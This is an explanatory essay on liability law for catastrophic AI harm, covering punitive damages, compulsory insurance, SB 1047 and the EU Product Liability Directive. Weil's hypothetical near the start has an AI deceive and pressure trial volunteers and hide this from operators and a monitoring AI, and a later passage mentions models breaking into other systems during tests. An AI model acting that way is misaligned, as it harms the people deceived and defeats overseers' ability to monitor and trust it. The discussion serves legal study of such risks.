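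His tool is punitive damages, which a court can add to a victim's compensation, usually to punish outrageous behaviour. Weil would use them when an AI system causes a limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one. In an example from Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a company asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its operators and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also concludes that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

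0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

$2 billion ÷ 100 victims = $20 million each

Each victim would receive $20.1 million. The company would pay for the actual injuries and for the catastrophe that its system might have caused.

Existing law would have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have never based an award on injuries that did not occur. The award in the example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil accepted that these changes were a lot to ask of judges and thought legislatures were more likely to make them.

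Another difficulty is that the jury has to estimate the risk. If it had put the risk at 0.02 percent, the company would owe a tenth as much, and there is no accepted way to choose between the two figures. Weil replied that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator can require a sensible precaution without putting a number on the danger, which the jury has to do.

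Weil considered the absence of near misses a more serious limit. Suppose a developer deploys ten systems, each with the same 0.2 percent risk, and only one of them fails in a small way first. The expected harm from all ten is $20 billion, but the court charges the developer for only $2 billion of it. Developers who expect few such failures will discount the penalty accordingly. They might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a large one less likely. Weil therefore wanted courts to award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

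A court can add punitive damages only if there is a valid claim, so a near miss also has to injure someone in a way that the law recognises. The incidents of 2026, in which models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, look much like the warnings Weil had in mind. But Ramakrishnan considered a similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database and forces the company to spend money on defence without damaging anything. He concluded that tort law currently offers that company nothing.

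### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil's other main proposal was to make developers buy liability insurance, with the required cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither get an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model, so the requirement would work much like a licence issued by insurers. Developers would bear the cost from the start, so the scheme would also restrain executives who underrate the danger. Weil admitted that this was a hybrid of liability and regulation.

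Insurers may not want that job. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that insurers normally insist on a cap and might be unable to cover an unprecedented risk of unknown size. Some researchers also think people exaggerate how closely insurers supervise their customers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommended a narrower scheme, with compulsory cover for certain AI applications, strict liability for some harms and larger punitive damages for catastrophes that insurers cannot cover.

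The United States had faced a similar problem with nuclear power. No insurer in the 1950s would cover a serious reactor accident in full, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought as much private insurance as they could get, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor operators. Each reactor now carries $500 million of its own insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs above that.

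Weil opposed copying this for AI. He argued that engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can require it, whereas nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He concluded that developers should carry the whole risk, since a cap would remove their reason to worry about the worst outcomes. He was answering van der Merwe and colleagues, who had cited the act only as an example of a statute that changes liability rules. The cap is a poor fit, as $16 billion is less than 2 percent of the loss in Weil's example. The pool is more attractive, because it gives each company a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

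### Negligence or strict liability?

Weil favours strict liability because he thinks negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a dangerous model. The victim has to name a precaution the company should have taken, and he argues that, under current law, "don't build it" is not one. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. Ramakrishnan seems to be right about the law, but the drug case depends on what the company should have known. A developer surprised by a model that had passed every test would be in a stronger position than the drug company.

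They also disagree about how to account for a model's benefits. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Strict liability would make its developer pay for the attacks but give no credit for those the model prevented, so a developer might withhold a model that would make the world safer overall. Weil replies that governments can reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. That would work if officials could identify the benefits in advance, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses.

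Any form of liability can discourage a company from looking for danger, because its own test results may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan suggested extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause, and personal liability for directors who never hired independent evaluators. He doubted that even these would be enough, and warned that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it. He thought the government must require testing before any harm occurs and use liability as a supplement.

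Weil would put liability ahead of regulation. He argued that regulators know less about AI than the companies do and can enforce only existing safety methods, while a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to invent better ones. But he conceded that his system would not cover some harms. No court would hold a company liable if it published a model's weights, foreign rivals learned from them, and a third company then rushed out something dangerous.

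### Why no rule came out of the window

The president's limited legal authority almost completely explains the gap in the executive order. A president cannot give one citizen a new right to sue another, but Congress can, and so can the states, which make most tort law through their own courts. Campaigners could therefore seek a reporting threshold from the White House, but to get strict liability they had to persuade Congress, or fifty state legislatures and court systems.

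Too few people had prepared work on liability for catastrophic harm. Ramakrishnan found that legal scholars had written mostly about narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices. Those who turned to chatbots in 2023 tended to ask whether a company was liable when its model defamed someone. RAND had supplied officials with thresholds in the spring of 2023, but it had no comparable guide to liability until 2024, when Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They concluded that developers already faced a considerable risk of liability, especially those whose safety practices lagged behind the best in the industry, but that nobody could say with confidence how courts would apply existing rules.

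Industry opposition is harder to document for 2023, when there was little to oppose. Software companies had certainly benefited from the existing law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that American attempts to make software developers generally liable have mostly failed, though no law exempts them. Liability probably also seemed less urgent than licensing, which would not exist unless governments introduced it, because courts could already apply tort law.

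### SB 1047 and its veto

The first serious attempt at a rule for catastrophes was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law, to avoid "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

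The bill gave victims no new right to sue. The state's attorney general could sue, sometimes before any harm had occurred, and could seek damages as well as fines. The fine for a first violation could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model just above the threshold. The bill did not require insurance or address harm that exceeded a company's assets.

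OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic at first preferred liability to supervision, asking the legislature to drop most enforcement before harm occurred and hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

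Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought advocates had tried to do too much with a small policy window. He argued that rules for dangers that do not yet exist have immediate costs but later benefits. He added that SB 1047's opponents had hardly softened after substantial concessions, and that next time they would already know each other. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed a year later. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks but does not make them liable for a catastrophe. A victim's lawyer could still use a company's published framework to argue that the company had been careless.

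RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* draws on three rounds of questions put to 24 American specialists in January and February 2025. The specialists saw little promise in most of the 11 types of measure they considered, and grew more sceptical as the rounds went on.

### Europe's product rules and the American lawsuits

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Part of the idea survives in a new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so companies must pay for harm from defects even if they were careful. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof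 excessively difficult.

The directive also stops member states from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect. They could previously set a cap as low as €70 million. This change makes the directive more relevant to a large disaster than the proposal that failed. However, only individuals can claim, so a hospital or a power company would have to rely on other law, and the directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

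American legislators have mostly responded to harm that chatbots allegedly did to users. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Michigan and Florida have considered similar rights for children.

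In January 2026 Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a model before Google's. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Several American states also sued OpenAI in 2026.

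These cases may establish what counts as reasonable care in testing a model, but none will settle who pays for a disaster. Ramakrishnan has proposed letting juries infer carelessness without further evidence when a model behaves in a plainly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a suicide. He may be able to promote the idea through the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law American courts often follow. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names him and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as leaders of the institute's project on the subject.
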